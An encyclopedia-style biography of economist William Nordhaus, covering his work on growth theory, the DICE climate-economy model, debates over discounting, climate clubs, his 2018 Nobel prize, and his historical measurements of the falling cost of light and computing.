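# William Nordhaus: economist of climate change, technical progress and the economic singularity

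## Education, career and early work

William Dawbney Nordhaus (31 May 1941 – 30 October 2026) was an American economist who worked at Yale University for more than fifty years. He is best known for DICE, a model that joins economic growth, carbon emissions and global warming in one set of equations. He shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Paul Romer, a theorist of technological change. He also spent much of his career measuring how fast technology improves. Late in life he asked whether computing and artificial intelligence were about to make economic growth accelerate without limit, and he proposed ways to test that idea with ordinary economic statistics, which make his work relevant to the debate on AI and growth.

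In his autobiographical essay *Looking Backward, Looking Forward* (2024), Nordhaus named technological change, environmental accounting, and energy and climate as the themes of his scholarly life, and traced them all to the economic theory of public goods. An inventor cannot stop others from profiting from a new idea once it is known, and the owner of a coal plant does not pay for the warming its emissions cause. Economists call both effects externalities, gains or harms to third parties that market prices leave out. Left alone, markets therefore produce too little innovation and too much pollution.

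### Training and the MIT thesis

Nordhaus spent a year at the Institut d'Études Politiques (Sciences Po) in Paris before finishing his bachelor's degree at Yale in 1963. *Nordhaus Reflects on Technology and Climate Change* (2024), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints his recollection that his economics professor in Paris was still absorbed in the theories of the 1820s. He completed his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1967 under Robert Solow, whose growth model was already standard.

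In a common version of Solow's model, a country's output Y depends on its capital K (machines and buildings), its labor L and the state of its technology A:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is the capital share, the part of national income that does not go to labor. From this production function economists can work out how much each ingredient contributes to growth:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × (growth of K) − (1 − α) × (growth of L)

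Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year, labor grows by 1%, and the capital share is one third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labor for about 0.67. The remaining 1.33 points are the growth of total factor productivity, also called multifactor productivity. Economists cannot observe it directly, and it includes the effects of new inventions and better management as well as any errors in measuring the inputs. In an interview with the journalist Willem Oltmans, in *On Growth* (1974), Nordhaus cited studies by John Kendrick and Edward Denison that put the rise in output per unit of input at 1.5% to 3% over the previous hundred years.

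In Solow's model this remainder governs long-run growth. Extra saving raises the level of output, and growth speeds up for some years or decades while capital builds up, but then it falls back to the pace that labor and technology allow. In *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972), Nordhaus and James Tobin, a senior colleague at Yale and later a Nobel laureate, wrote that policy could not permanently raise the growth rate unless someone found a way to speed up technological progress permanently. Much of the argument about AI and growth concerns that exception.

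But the model did not explain where technology came from. Economists usually assumed that A rose at a steady rate set outside the model. In his thesis, "A Theory of Endogenous Technological Change", Nordhaus tried to explain invention within the theory, as something people do for a return. He published an article and a book from this work in 1969, and in the book he analyzed how long a patent should last. A longer patent encourages invention by giving the inventor a larger reward, but it also delays the day when everyone can use the idea at cost, so the best length balances these two effects.

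Nordhaus called the underlying problem inappropriability. Inventors capture only a small part of the value they create, so they invent less than society would want. In passages that Conversable Economist reprinted, he used COVID-19 vaccines as an example. He estimated that if all the makers together gained $300 billion, they earned about 1% of the value of having the vaccine one year earlier.

The columnist David Warsh pointed out in *Climate change and economic modeling* that Nordhaus had begun with the problem Romer later solved, but that Nordhaus's thesis, for reasons that have "never been entirely clear", drew too little attention for him to pursue it. Romer took up the problem in the early 1980s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2018* (2018), described both men's work as building on Solow's model.

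### Posts at Yale and in public life

Nordhaus joined the Yale faculty in 1967 and never left it for long. He became a full professor in 1973 and a Sterling Professor, Yale's highest rank, in 2001 (American Academy of Political and Social Science, *About William D. Nordhaus*). From 1972 he also belonged to the Brookings Panel on Economic Activity, where leading economists debated new papers on inflation, unemployment and oil. Robert Litan, who took notes there as a research assistant, remembered Nordhaus at 32 as one of the panel's younger stars, at meetings that Solow and Tobin also attended (*The Great Bill Nordhaus, RIP*, 2026). A year at a research institute near Vienna in 1974–75 turned his attention to global warming.

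From 1977 to 1979 he served on President Jimmy Carter's Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the White House. He worked there on how to measure the costs and benefits of proposed regulations, a practice the federal government made part of its rule-making in 1981. He later served Yale as provost, the chief academic officer, from 1986 to 1988, and as vice president for finance and administration in 1992–93.

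Nordhaus reached a wider audience through *Economics*, the textbook Paul Samuelson first published in 1948. He coauthored it from the twelfth edition in 1985 to the nineteenth in 2009. He was president of the American Economic Association in 2014 and chaired the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston around the same time.

### Four early papers

Between 1972 and 1975 Nordhaus published four papers on seemingly unrelated subjects, using much the same method in each. He took a large claim that was under discussion at the time, wrote down a model simple enough to follow, and put numbers to it where he could find them.

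*Is Growth Obsolete?* examined the claim that economic growth had become a statistical illusion, with rising output hiding pollution, congestion and waste. Nordhaus and Tobin partly agreed, because gross national product (GNP) counts production, while what matters to people is consumption. They therefore rearranged the national accounts into a Measure of Economic Welfare. They removed spending that gives nobody direct satisfaction, such as the cost of commuting, policing and defense. American defense spending had risen from $0.5 billion in 1929 to $50 billion in 1965, and they saw no reason to think this had made the country safer. By their estimate, such "regrettable" and overhead expenses had grown from 8% to 16% of GNP over those years. They added the value of leisure, housework and the services of durable goods, and made a deduction for the unpleasantness of city life.

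They also asked how much a country can consume without leaving its successors worse off. In the simplest case, without technical progress, their answer per worker is

sustainable consumption = f(k) − δk − gk

where f(k) is output per worker, k is capital per worker, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and g is the growth rate of the labor force. The term δk replaces worn-out machines. The term gk equips the new workers, and ordinary net national product leaves it out. With technical progress in the picture, Nordhaus and Tobin required capital to keep up with technology as well, and this growth requirement came to about 16% of GNP in 1965.

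On their preferred assumptions, welfare per head had still grown since 1929, though more slowly than net national product per head. This result depends heavily on how leisure is valued, because leisure is such a large item. Adjusting the value of an hour off work for the rise in wages makes it worth the same in 1965 as in 1929, while adjusting for consumer prices makes it worth far more in 1965, because real wages had risen. No data can settle which method is right. They concluded that there was no reason at the time to halt growth to save natural resources, but good reason to make people pay the full social cost of the resources they used. In 1989 Herman Daly and John Cobb developed the better-known Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare, with this paper as one of its starting points.

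Jay Forrester, a computer pioneer at MIT, had meanwhile reached a much darker answer. In *World Dynamics* (1971) he simulated the world's population, capital, resources and pollution, and his computer runs ended in decline. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by a team that built on his work, brought the message to a mass audience. Nordhaus replied in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973) and explained his objections plainly in the interview with Oltmans. Until someone checked the equations against evidence, he said, the model referred to nothing: "It could refer to an ant colony." Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, whereas almost every empirical study found the opposite. He had left out technical progress. He had also left out prices, so nobody in his simulated world saves, recycles or looks for a substitute as a resource runs short.

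Forrester's model also had economic faults. *Bill Nordhaus (1941-2026)* (Decker, 2026) explains that in Forrester's equations, doubling both the mines and the forges would quadruple the output of iron, where common sense suggests it would double. Forrester also made output depend on how much of a resource remained in the ground, when it should depend on how much people were extracting.

Nordhaus then built a simplified version of the model and changed its assumptions. With population growth at zero or slightly below, the model produced greater affluence than the world had ever known instead of collapse. He took a lasting lesson about method from this, telling Oltmans that with forty-three nonlinear relations, "you don't have a prayer of understanding what you've built."

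Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied to the critique at almost the same length in *The Debate on World Dynamics*. Ugo Bardi, who defends *The Limits to Growth*, has read Nordhaus's paper as an attack on system dynamics, Forrester's whole method of modeling economies. Nordhaus showed that the forecast of collapse depended on a few untested assumptions. He did not show that collapse was impossible, and he admitted to Oltmans that nobody could say how fast technology would have to improve to keep the system going. Fifty years later he wrote that such predictions had fared badly. The widespread famines forecast in the 1970s never came, but by Nordhaus's own account Forrester's model put the fall in living standards at 2050 and the catastrophe at 2070, and those dates are still ahead.

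He supplied the missing prices himself in "The Allocation of Energy Resources", also from 1973. Here he looked for the cheapest way to meet the world's demand for energy over the very long run, given finite stocks of oil, gas and coal. His main device was the backstop technology, a source of energy that costs more than oil but practically never runs out. For him this meant nuclear breeder reactors. The cost of the backstop sets a ceiling on the price of oil, and from that ceiling one can reason back to the present. Owners will leave oil in the ground only if the profit on it grows as fast as money in the bank, so the scarcity premium in its price has to rise at the rate of interest r. If the backstop costs b, pumping oil costs c, and the changeover comes in T years, then

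scarcity premium today = (b − c) / (1 + r)^T

If the backstop costs $10 a barrel more than pumping oil and takes over in 50 years, the premium today is 87 cents at 5% interest and less than 9 cents at 10%. A finite stock of oil is therefore not in itself a reason for a high price now. But the result depends heavily on the interest rate and on the backstop arriving roughly when expected, and breeder reactors never became a cheap general source of power.

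In "The Political Business Cycle" (1975), Nordhaus assumed that politicians in office want to win the next election, whereas economists had tended to picture the state as a benevolent planner. He also assumed that voters have short memories and judge politicians by the recent state of the economy. Low interest rates and public spending reduce unemployment quickly, while the inflation they cause takes longer to build. A government facing such voters will therefore stimulate the economy before the election and restrain it early in the new term, so that people have time to forget. Nordhaus compared unemployment with election dates in nine democracies and found a marked pattern in the United States, Germany and New Zealand, but little sign of one in Britain, Canada, Australia or Japan. Later economists objected that voters and firms who anticipate the stimulus will stop being fooled by it, which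 may be part of the reason the evidence has stayed mixed.

### Death and assessments

Nordhaus died of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, in New Haven on 30 October 2026, at the age of 85. Several people he had trained wrote tributes. Paul Krugman, who had been his research assistant on the energy paper as an undergraduate, called him "my first great mentor" in *RIP Bill Nordhaus* (2026) and said Nordhaus had taught him how to frame a model that makes sense of a complex real problem. In *Remembering William D. Nordhaus* (2026), Gary Yohe described a 1981 telephone call that led the two of them to write a chapter of a National Research Council report on climate. They traced ten sources of uncertainty through a small model and found that human welfare would depend at least as much on how easily economies could replace fossil fuels as on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

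Eli Fenichel, Lint Barrage and Robert Gordon wrote in *Nature* that Nordhaus had "little concern for personal recognition". MIT News excerpted their obituary in *William D. Nordhaus obituary*. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins compared Nordhaus to Henry Ford, who did not make the first car. In Resources for the Future's *Remembering William Nordhaus, with Robert Stavins*, Stavins said that other models of climate and the economy existed, but that Nordhaus made a better one and published all the code from the beginning, which was very unusual at the time.

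Warsh noted in 2018 that some critics blamed Nordhaus's cautious estimates for encouraging denial and delay on climate change. Decker thinks Nordhaus's framework is the only sensible one, but he found its numbers shaky. He wrote that too many estimates of the damage from warming rest only on the fact that hot countries tend to be poorer than cold ones.

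## The DICE climate model and the 2018 Nobel prize

Nordhaus began studying climate change through his work on energy. He spent 1974–75 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Laxenburg, near Vienna, where researchers from both sides of the Cold War built models together. He had just calculated the cheapest way to supply the world with energy, counting only the production cost of coal. *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (Nordhaus 1975) added carbon dioxide emissions to the calculation. He thought carbon dioxide would probably be the first man-made emission to change the global climate, with a significant rise in temperature by the end of the century. Estimates at the time put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at between 0.6°C and 2.4°C, while his later models use 3°C.

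In the paper, Nordhaus set out four possible responses. Countries could emit less, offset the harm (for instance by putting carbon into the deep ocean or painting roofs white), take carbon back out of the air, or do nothing. He labeled the last option "Natures way and pray" and ruled it out. He wrote that doing nothing meant leaving the matter to markets in which the price of climatic disruption was zero.

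That zero price makes emissions an externality, and the harm falls on people all over the world, mostly in later decades. The usual remedy, which goes back to the British economist A. C. Pigou in the 1920s, is to charge each emitter a price equal to the harm. A government can do this for smoke that stays within its borders, but it has little reason to act alone on carbon dioxide. If one more ton does $50 of harm worldwide and a country bears 4% of it, that country saves itself only $2 by not emitting the ton. In his Nobel lecture, Nordhaus (2022) grouped warming with the plague and nuclear proliferation as problems that both markets and national governments struggle to control.

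In 1975 Nordhaus could not say what the right carbon price was, because nobody had usable estimates of the harm from warming, so he set a limit and looked for the cheapest way to stay under it. He reasoned that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over several hundred thousand years, and histories of the 2°C target often start with this remark. Five years later, in *Thinking About Carbon Dioxide*, he noted that almost all the scientific work had gone into the carbon cycle and the climate. Only a handful of papers dealt with economic effects, and nobody had weighed costs against benefits. He built DICE to do that, and published the first version in 1992.

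### One cycle through the model

DICE treats the world as a single economy and moves forward in five-year steps. A related model, RICE, divides the world into regions. The Nobel Prize's *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018) describes a version with eight. The equations below come from DICE-2023, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) presented in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*.

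The cycle begins with output, using Solow's production function and two deductions:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions and Ω is the share lost to climate damage. Production causes emissions:

E = (σ × Y + emissions from land use) × (1 − μ)

Here Y is output, σ is the carbon dioxide released per unit of output, and the control rate μ is the fraction of emissions that policy removes. Even without policy, σ falls by about 1.5% a year at first.

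Oceans and plants absorb part of the carbon people emit, but a smaller share as total emissions grow. About 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon would still be in the air a century later, compared with about 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tons. The carbon that stays in the air traps heat in proportion to the logarithm of its concentration, so each doubling adds 3.93 watts per square meter. A doubling eventually warms the surface by 3°C, with a delay because the oceans heat up slowly.

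Warming then reduces output through the damage function. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, an earlier draft, gave its coefficient:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

where T is warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. At 3°C the loss is 0.003467 × 9 = 0.0312, or 3.1% of world output in that year. A survey of published studies supplies 1.6 points of this. Another point comes from a study of tipping points, abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The last half point is a judgment about harms that nobody has measured well. At 4.5°C the loss is 7.0%, but Barrage and Nordhaus warned against relying on the formula above 4°C. Lower output leaves less to invest, the next period starts with less capital, and the cycle repeats.

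Cutting emissions has its own cost:

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

In 2020 θ was 0.109, so removing all emissions in that year would have cost 10.9% of output. Removing half would have cost 0.109 × 0.5^2.6, or 1.8%. The cost rises steeply as cuts deepen. DICE also uses the backstop technology from his 1973 energy paper, here meaning whatever can replace the last ton of fossil carbon, at $515 a ton in 2050. The exponent then gives the carbon price needed for a smaller cut μ, which is $515 × μ^1.6, or about $114 for a cut of 39%.

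What remains is to choose μ. Barrage and Nordhaus looked for the path of emission cuts and saving that makes total welfare as large as possible:

W = sum over all periods of L × [c^(1−η) / (1−η)] × Π

L is population and c is consumption per person. The exponent η makes an extra dollar count for less when it goes to a rich person than to a poor one, and Π is a discount factor that shrinks over time. On the best path, the cost of removing one more ton roughly equals the harm it prevents.

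| Policy | Warming in 2100 | Emissions cut in 2050 | Damage in 2100 (share of output) | Gain over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 3.6°C | 10% | 4.4% | – |
| Cost–benefit optimum | 2.6°C | 39% | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| 2°C limit | 2.0°C | 55% | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

The gains are present values, and the largest is slightly less than one year of world output. Holding warming to 2°C gives up only about a tenth of the gain from the optimal policy, so even by Nordhaus's estimates the stricter target is fairly cheap insurance. All these figures assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, an assumption Barrage and Nordhaus called highly optimistic.

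### Discounting and the Stern Review

Most of the harm from a ton emitted today comes decades from now, so the results depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits are marked down. Economists usually derive it from a rule named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + η × g

The first term, ρ, is pure impatience, meaning how much less a person's welfare counts for each year later that they live. The second term reflects rising incomes. If consumption grows at rate g, people in the future will be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them.

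Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, led a review for the British government that called in 2006 for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Stern saw no moral reason to give people less weight because they are born later, and set ρ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, the discount rate is 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%, the figure that *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) also gives. In his 2007 review of Stern's report, Nordhaus used ρ = 1.5% and η = 2. With growth of about 2%, this gives 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%, close to the return investors were earning on capital.

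Over a century the difference is enormous:

- at 1.4%, $100 of harm is worth 100 / 1.014^100 today, or about $25
- at 5.5%, it is worth 100 / 1.055^100, or about 47 cents

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that Stern's call for urgent action depended on the near-zero rate. When he put Stern's values into DICE, the warranted carbon price rose about tenfold. He then kept ρ at Stern's 0.1% but raised η until the model's interest rate matched the market again, and the price fell back to roughly its original level. Stern's case for drastic cuts therefore required a low η as well as equal treatment of all generations.

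Nordhaus illustrated the point with an imaginary "wrinkle" in the climate that would reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200, forever. On Stern's assumptions, people today should give up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it. When η = 1, each year's loss lowers welfare by 0.001 units. At a discount rate of only 0.1%, these losses add up to about 0.82 units, the same as losing 56% of consumption for one year.

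Defenders of Stern replied that market interest rates reflect how people trade off their own money over their own lives, and so are weak evidence of what they owe to people not yet born. *Discounting Nordhaus* adds that the returns Nordhaus relied on reflect the saving of people who own capital, so a planner who copies them adopts the preferences of capital owners. Nordhaus responded by pointing to the opportunity cost of climate projects with low returns. A dollar invested at 5.5% grows to about $211 in a century, while a climate project that returns 1.4% turns it into $4. This argument works only if someone makes the better investment and passes on the proceeds, and no institution exists to guarantee that for a hundred years.

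The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took a position between them. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he was skeptical of Stern's formal analysis but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than either side admitted. This uncertainty favors the lower rate. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right, the $100 of harm is worth the average of $24.90 and $0.47, or about $12.70. A single rate of 2.1%, well below the midpoint of 3.45%, gives the same result.

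### How the estimates changed

Governments use DICE and similar models mainly to calculate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. When Barrage and Nordhaus reran the 1992 model for their draft, it gave $18 a ton in 2019 dollars. Nordhaus's 2017 estimate from DICE-2016 was $31, in 2010 dollars, for a ton emitted in 2015. Barrage and Nordhaus estimated $66 for a ton emitted in 2020 under current policy and $50 on the optimal path, where the world stays cooler and each ton does less harm. The optimal warming in 2100 fell from about 3.5°C in DICE-2016 to 2.6°C in their draft.

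The main reason is that the damage coefficient nearly doubled. The surveyed studies now implied a loss of 1.6% at 3°C, up from 1.2%, and the tipping-point estimate was new. Barrage and Nordhaus also let policy reduce methane and other gases that earlier versions had taken as given, which increased the emissions policy could affect in 2020 by about 40%. They replaced the carbon cycle and changed how the discount rate is calculated. The rate now starts at 4.5%, which is a risk-free return of 2% plus half of the 5% premium that investors earn on risky assets. They include half the premium because they assume the payoff from climate projects partly follows the wider economy. The rate declines over time because future growth is uncertain.

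The discount rate still affects the social cost of carbon more than anything else does. In DICE-2023, the 2020 figure is $32 at a constant rate of 5%, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses a separate model, GIVE, and estimates $185 at a rate of 2%. The US government was using $51 at the time. Most of the apparent gap between Nordhaus's estimate and the higher one from GIVE comes from discounting.

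Critics can accept Nordhaus's framework and still reject his optimum. In DICE-2023, the 2°C target passes the cost–benefit test if the discount rate is 2%, or if damage at 3°C is 9% of output, as one rival survey suggests. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* had reached a similar result using DICE-2013 and a damage curve based on how past temperatures affected economic growth.

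The 1992 model's projections have a mixed record. For 2015, it projected 399 parts per million of carbon dioxide and 1.17°C of warming; the actual figures were 402 and 1.15°C. But it projected world output of $109 trillion in 2100, while DICE-2023 projects $774 trillion. Barrage and Nordhaus called the history of their output projections "a complete disaster," although part of the gap comes from a different way of converting currencies.

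### Objections to the model

Weitzman's deeper concern was catastrophe. In 2009 he showed that if the probability of extreme warming falls slowly enough as the warming gets worse, the expected loss has no upper limit. When η is above 1, welfare drops toward minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, so even a small chance of ruin can outweigh all other outcomes. The quadratic damage function obscures this danger because it puts the loss from 6°C of warming at 12.5% of output, whereas Weitzman suggested 50%.

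Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs special conditions, including very thick tails and a willingness to pay almost anything to avoid a tiny risk of ruin. People do not behave this way about the risk of asteroid strikes or of their own deaths. He also argued that disaster would require a sensitive climate, severe damage and a failure of policy all at once, and that governments could change course as they learned. His reply weakens the claim of unlimited loss, but it does not justify using the average case, and it depends on the warning arriving in time.

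In 2013 the MIT economist Robert Pindyck called the whole class of models "close to useless" for policy. Modelers could obtain almost any social cost of carbon by choosing the discount rate, he wrote, and had neither theory nor data to support their damage functions at high temperatures, so their precise results gave a false impression of knowledge. Barrage and Nordhaus conceded much of this, calling the damage module highly uncertain, but defended small models as a way to see the main trade-offs clearly. They added that several recent models agree closely when they use the same discount rate. This is some evidence that DICE is not arbitrary, but models can also agree because they omit the same things. The studies behind the DICE survey mostly omit biodiversity loss, extreme weather and social unrest.

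Stern later criticized how DICE models climate damage. In DICE, warming reduces each year's output, but technology improves at an assumed pace regardless of the climate. If warming also slowed growth, the losses would accumulate. Growth that was 0.2 percentage points lower for 80 years would leave output about 15% smaller. In 2015 Simon Dietz and Stern changed DICE so that warming also harmed capital or productivity, and made damage rise more steeply with temperature. They found that, with these changes, Nordhaus's framework supported deep cuts in emissions.

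The Australian economist Steve Keen went further and called the damage numbers worthless. He mainly criticized a 1991 paper in which Nordhaus judged that climate change would have almost no effect on about 87% of the American economy, mostly work done indoors. Indoor businesses are sheltered from heat, but they still need food, power, ports and customers. Keen also objected to using today's differences between hot and cold places to predict the effects of warming the whole planet. DICE-2023 partly addresses these objections by including allowances for tipping points and missing harms. These add only 1.5 percentage points to damages at 3°C of warming, and Keen and colleagues think the tipping-point study behind most of that increase is badly wrong too.

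### Climate clubs

DICE calculates the best climate policy on the assumption that all countries cooperate. In a 2015 lecture, Nordhaus addressed the problem that countries gain by leaving emissions cuts to others. He proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into each product, because its purpose is to make staying out cost more than joining. In his simulations, agreements without penalties collapsed, while a carbon price of $25 a ton and tariffs of a few percent led most regions to join. Much higher carbon prices were harder to sustain. He acknowledged that such tariffs would require changes to international trade law.

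Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour tested the idea in *Econometrica* in 2025 with a detailed model of world trade. They estimated that a club could achieve 33–68% of the globally optimal carbon reduction, depending on which countries start it. A more familiar proposal, border taxes based on the carbon content of imports, achieved very little by comparison, mainly because such taxes give foreign firms little reason to clean up their production.

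### The 2018 Nobel prize

Nordhaus and Romer shared the prize equally. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Integrating innovation and climate with economic growth* (2018) gives Nordhaus's citation as "for integrating climate change into long-run macroeconomic analysis" and Romer's as "for integrating technological innovations into long-run macroeconomic analysis".

In a theory published in 1990, Romer had explained where new technology comes from, a question that Solow's model left open and that Nordhaus had tried to answer in his thesis. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of factories at once. The first copy of a new drug or program is expensive and later copies cost almost nothing, so a firm will invest in research only if patents or secrecy let it charge more than the cost of a copy. Ideas do not have the diminishing returns that extra machines do, so growth based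 on them can continue indefinitely. In the theory, inventors still cannot capture the full value of their ideas, which supports the case for research subsidies and carefully limited patents.

The committee paired Nordhaus with Paul Romer because both had extended Solow's growth model with an externality that reaches the whole world. DICE, however, does not include Romer's account of innovation as a response to economic incentives. Technology in the model improves at a rate set from outside, as in Solow's, so a carbon price does not speed up the invention of cleaner energy. Barrage and Nordhaus listed this among the open problems in their 2023 draft and described the evidence that innovation responds to prices as overwhelming.

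The prize was announced on 8 October 2018, the same day that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body, published its report on 1.5°C of warming. The panel warned that 2°C would destroy more than 99% of warm-water coral reefs. In Nordhaus's model at the time, the optimal warming in 2100 was about 3.5°C. Some climate scientists objected that this figure made warming they considered dangerous seem respectable, and that a smooth damage curve made no sense for ice sheets and ecosystems that can collapse past a threshold. When Nordhaus surveyed experts in 1994, natural scientists' estimates of damage were already 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists.

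## Measuring technical progress and modeling runaway growth

In the 1990s Nordhaus returned to technology, the subject of his thesis, and asked whether economists were measuring it correctly. Statisticians estimate a country's real output by dividing total spending by a price index, so an index that overstates inflation makes growth look slower than it was. The risk of this error is greatest when a new product replaces an old one. To see how large the error could get, Nordhaus studied light, which people have always wanted and can measure in physical units.

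### The price of light

Nordhaus tracked the cost of light itself, measured in lumen-hours, rather than the prices of candles, then kerosene, then bulbs and electricity, as is usual. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes him experimenting with wood fires, oil lamps and light meters. A candle gives off about 13 lumens and a traditional 60-watt bulb 860, so 1,000 lumen-hours is about 77 hours of candlelight, or 70 minutes of light from the bulb.

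He then calculated how long a person had to work to get that much light. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) republishes the series, which runs from prehistory to 1992. According to HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, Nordhaus estimated that it took Paleolithic people 58 hours, mostly spent gathering wood, and that it took about five hours in 1800. By 1992 it took less than half a second. Much of the gain came from better lamps. A sesame-oil lamp gave 0.06 lumens per watt, an early gas lamp gave 0.25, an 1883 electric bulb gave 2.6, and a 1992 compact fluorescent bulb gave about 68. Fuel also became cheaper, and wages rose. In a radio program carried by WFDD, Nordhaus said that a day's labor bought ten minutes of light in Babylonian times and about five hours once kerosene arrived.

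Conventional price indexes miss most of this because the largest gains come when people switch from one technology to another. Suppose an evening's light costs 40 cents by candle and 4 cents by a new bulb. An index that adds the bulb only after it has replaced the candle records no change, although the price of light has fallen by 90%. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus estimated that this method had understated the growth of lighting output since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or 3.6% to 3.9% a year.

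However, lighting is a small part of the economy. If it makes up 1% of spending, an error of that size lowers measured growth by less than 0.04 percentage points. How much official figures understate overall growth depends on how many other goods resemble lighting. Travel and medicine probably do to some extent, but haircuts hardly do.

### What innovators keep

Light became so cheap that the people who bought it must have received most of the benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated how the gains from innovation are divided. The title refers to Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who saw temporary monopoly profit as the reward for innovation. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits across American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and concluded that innovators had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations.

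Two things make the share so small. Innovators capture only about 7% of the gain at the start, and competitors then wear this profit away at about 20% a year, while the benefit to society continues. If a gain lasts forever and one discounts the future at 9%, for example, the innovator's share of its present value is

0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) = 2.2%

The estimate is indirect because it comes from movements in total profits rather than the histories of particular inventions, and some inventions did far better than average. It still implies that technology companies' profits are a poor guide to how much their products are worth. Most of the value reaches buyers as lower prices, which price indexes have trouble recording.

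### From hand arithmetic to microprocessors

Computing was an even more extreme case than light. Economists had studied computer prices since the 1950s, but almost nobody had compared modern machines with their predecessors. For *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from pencil and paper through mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and transistors to microprocessors.

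He defined one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who, calculating by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For machines built before the Second World War he relied mainly on addition speed, because addition was almost all they did. A 1909 report by the Burroughs company, for instance, showed that a clerk worked six times as fast with one of its adding machines. For machines built between the war and the 1970s he used formulas that also accounted for memory and the length of the numbers a computer could handle. For recent ones he used standard tests of tasks such as compressing files, playing chess and simulating the weather. He linked these measures into a single series.

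To convert a computer's speed into a cost of computation, Nordhaus assumed that interest and wear each cost 10% of the machine's price a year, and spread the total over 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer then costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before operating costs such as electricity.

Nordhaus built his series by linking several different measures of computer performance, which could introduce errors that build up over time. To check it, he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. By this direct test, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion times in the linked series. The figures from before 1945 are much less reliable, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

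Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation. Measured in hours of work, it fell by a factor of 73 trillion. Almost all of the decline came after the mid-1940s:

| Period | Average fall in the cost of computing, per year |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–55 | 36% |
| 1955–65 | 35% |
| 1965–75 | 30% |
| 1975–85 | 19% |
| 1985–95 | 52% |
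| 1995–2006 | 46% |

(These are ordinary yearly percentages. Nordhaus gave logarithmic rates, which are higher: 74% for 1985–95, for example.)

Electricity became about 6% cheaper a year relative to wages in its first half-century, while computer power became 47% cheaper a year (on a logarithmic scale) in the six decades after World War II. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s.

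Official statistics again showed a smaller decline. The government's price index for personal computers and workstations fell by about 27% a year between 1993 and 2004, while Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing power fell by about 44% a year between 1990 and 2002. One reason is that official indexes were based on components such as memory and disk size instead of on how fast the machine performed a task. But part of the gap reflects a real difference between the price of a computer and the cost of computing power. In late 2005, the processor in an $809 Dell cost only $218, and the prices of the case, disks and ports did not fall nearly as fast.

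### Baumol's cost disease and the puzzle of slow growth

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why the whole economy might slow down despite such progress in one industry. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay must still keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying them, a growing share of all spending goes to activities where productivity hardly improves, a problem Baumol called the cost disease.

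If productivity rises by 5% a year in one half of the economy and not at all in the other, overall growth is 2.5%. If the stagnant sector's share of spending then rises to 80%, overall growth falls to 1%, even though neither sector has become less productive.

Nordhaus's *Baumol's Diseases* (2008) tested the theory on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Prices in the stagnant industries clearly rose relative to others, and their real output fell behind. Yet these industries tended to take a growing share of spending, which lowered overall productivity growth. Nordhaus later described the link between slow productivity growth and a rising share of spending as only marginally statistically significant, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for rising relative prices. A 2023 article, *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, argues that the model still explains why services such as health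 and education become more expensive.

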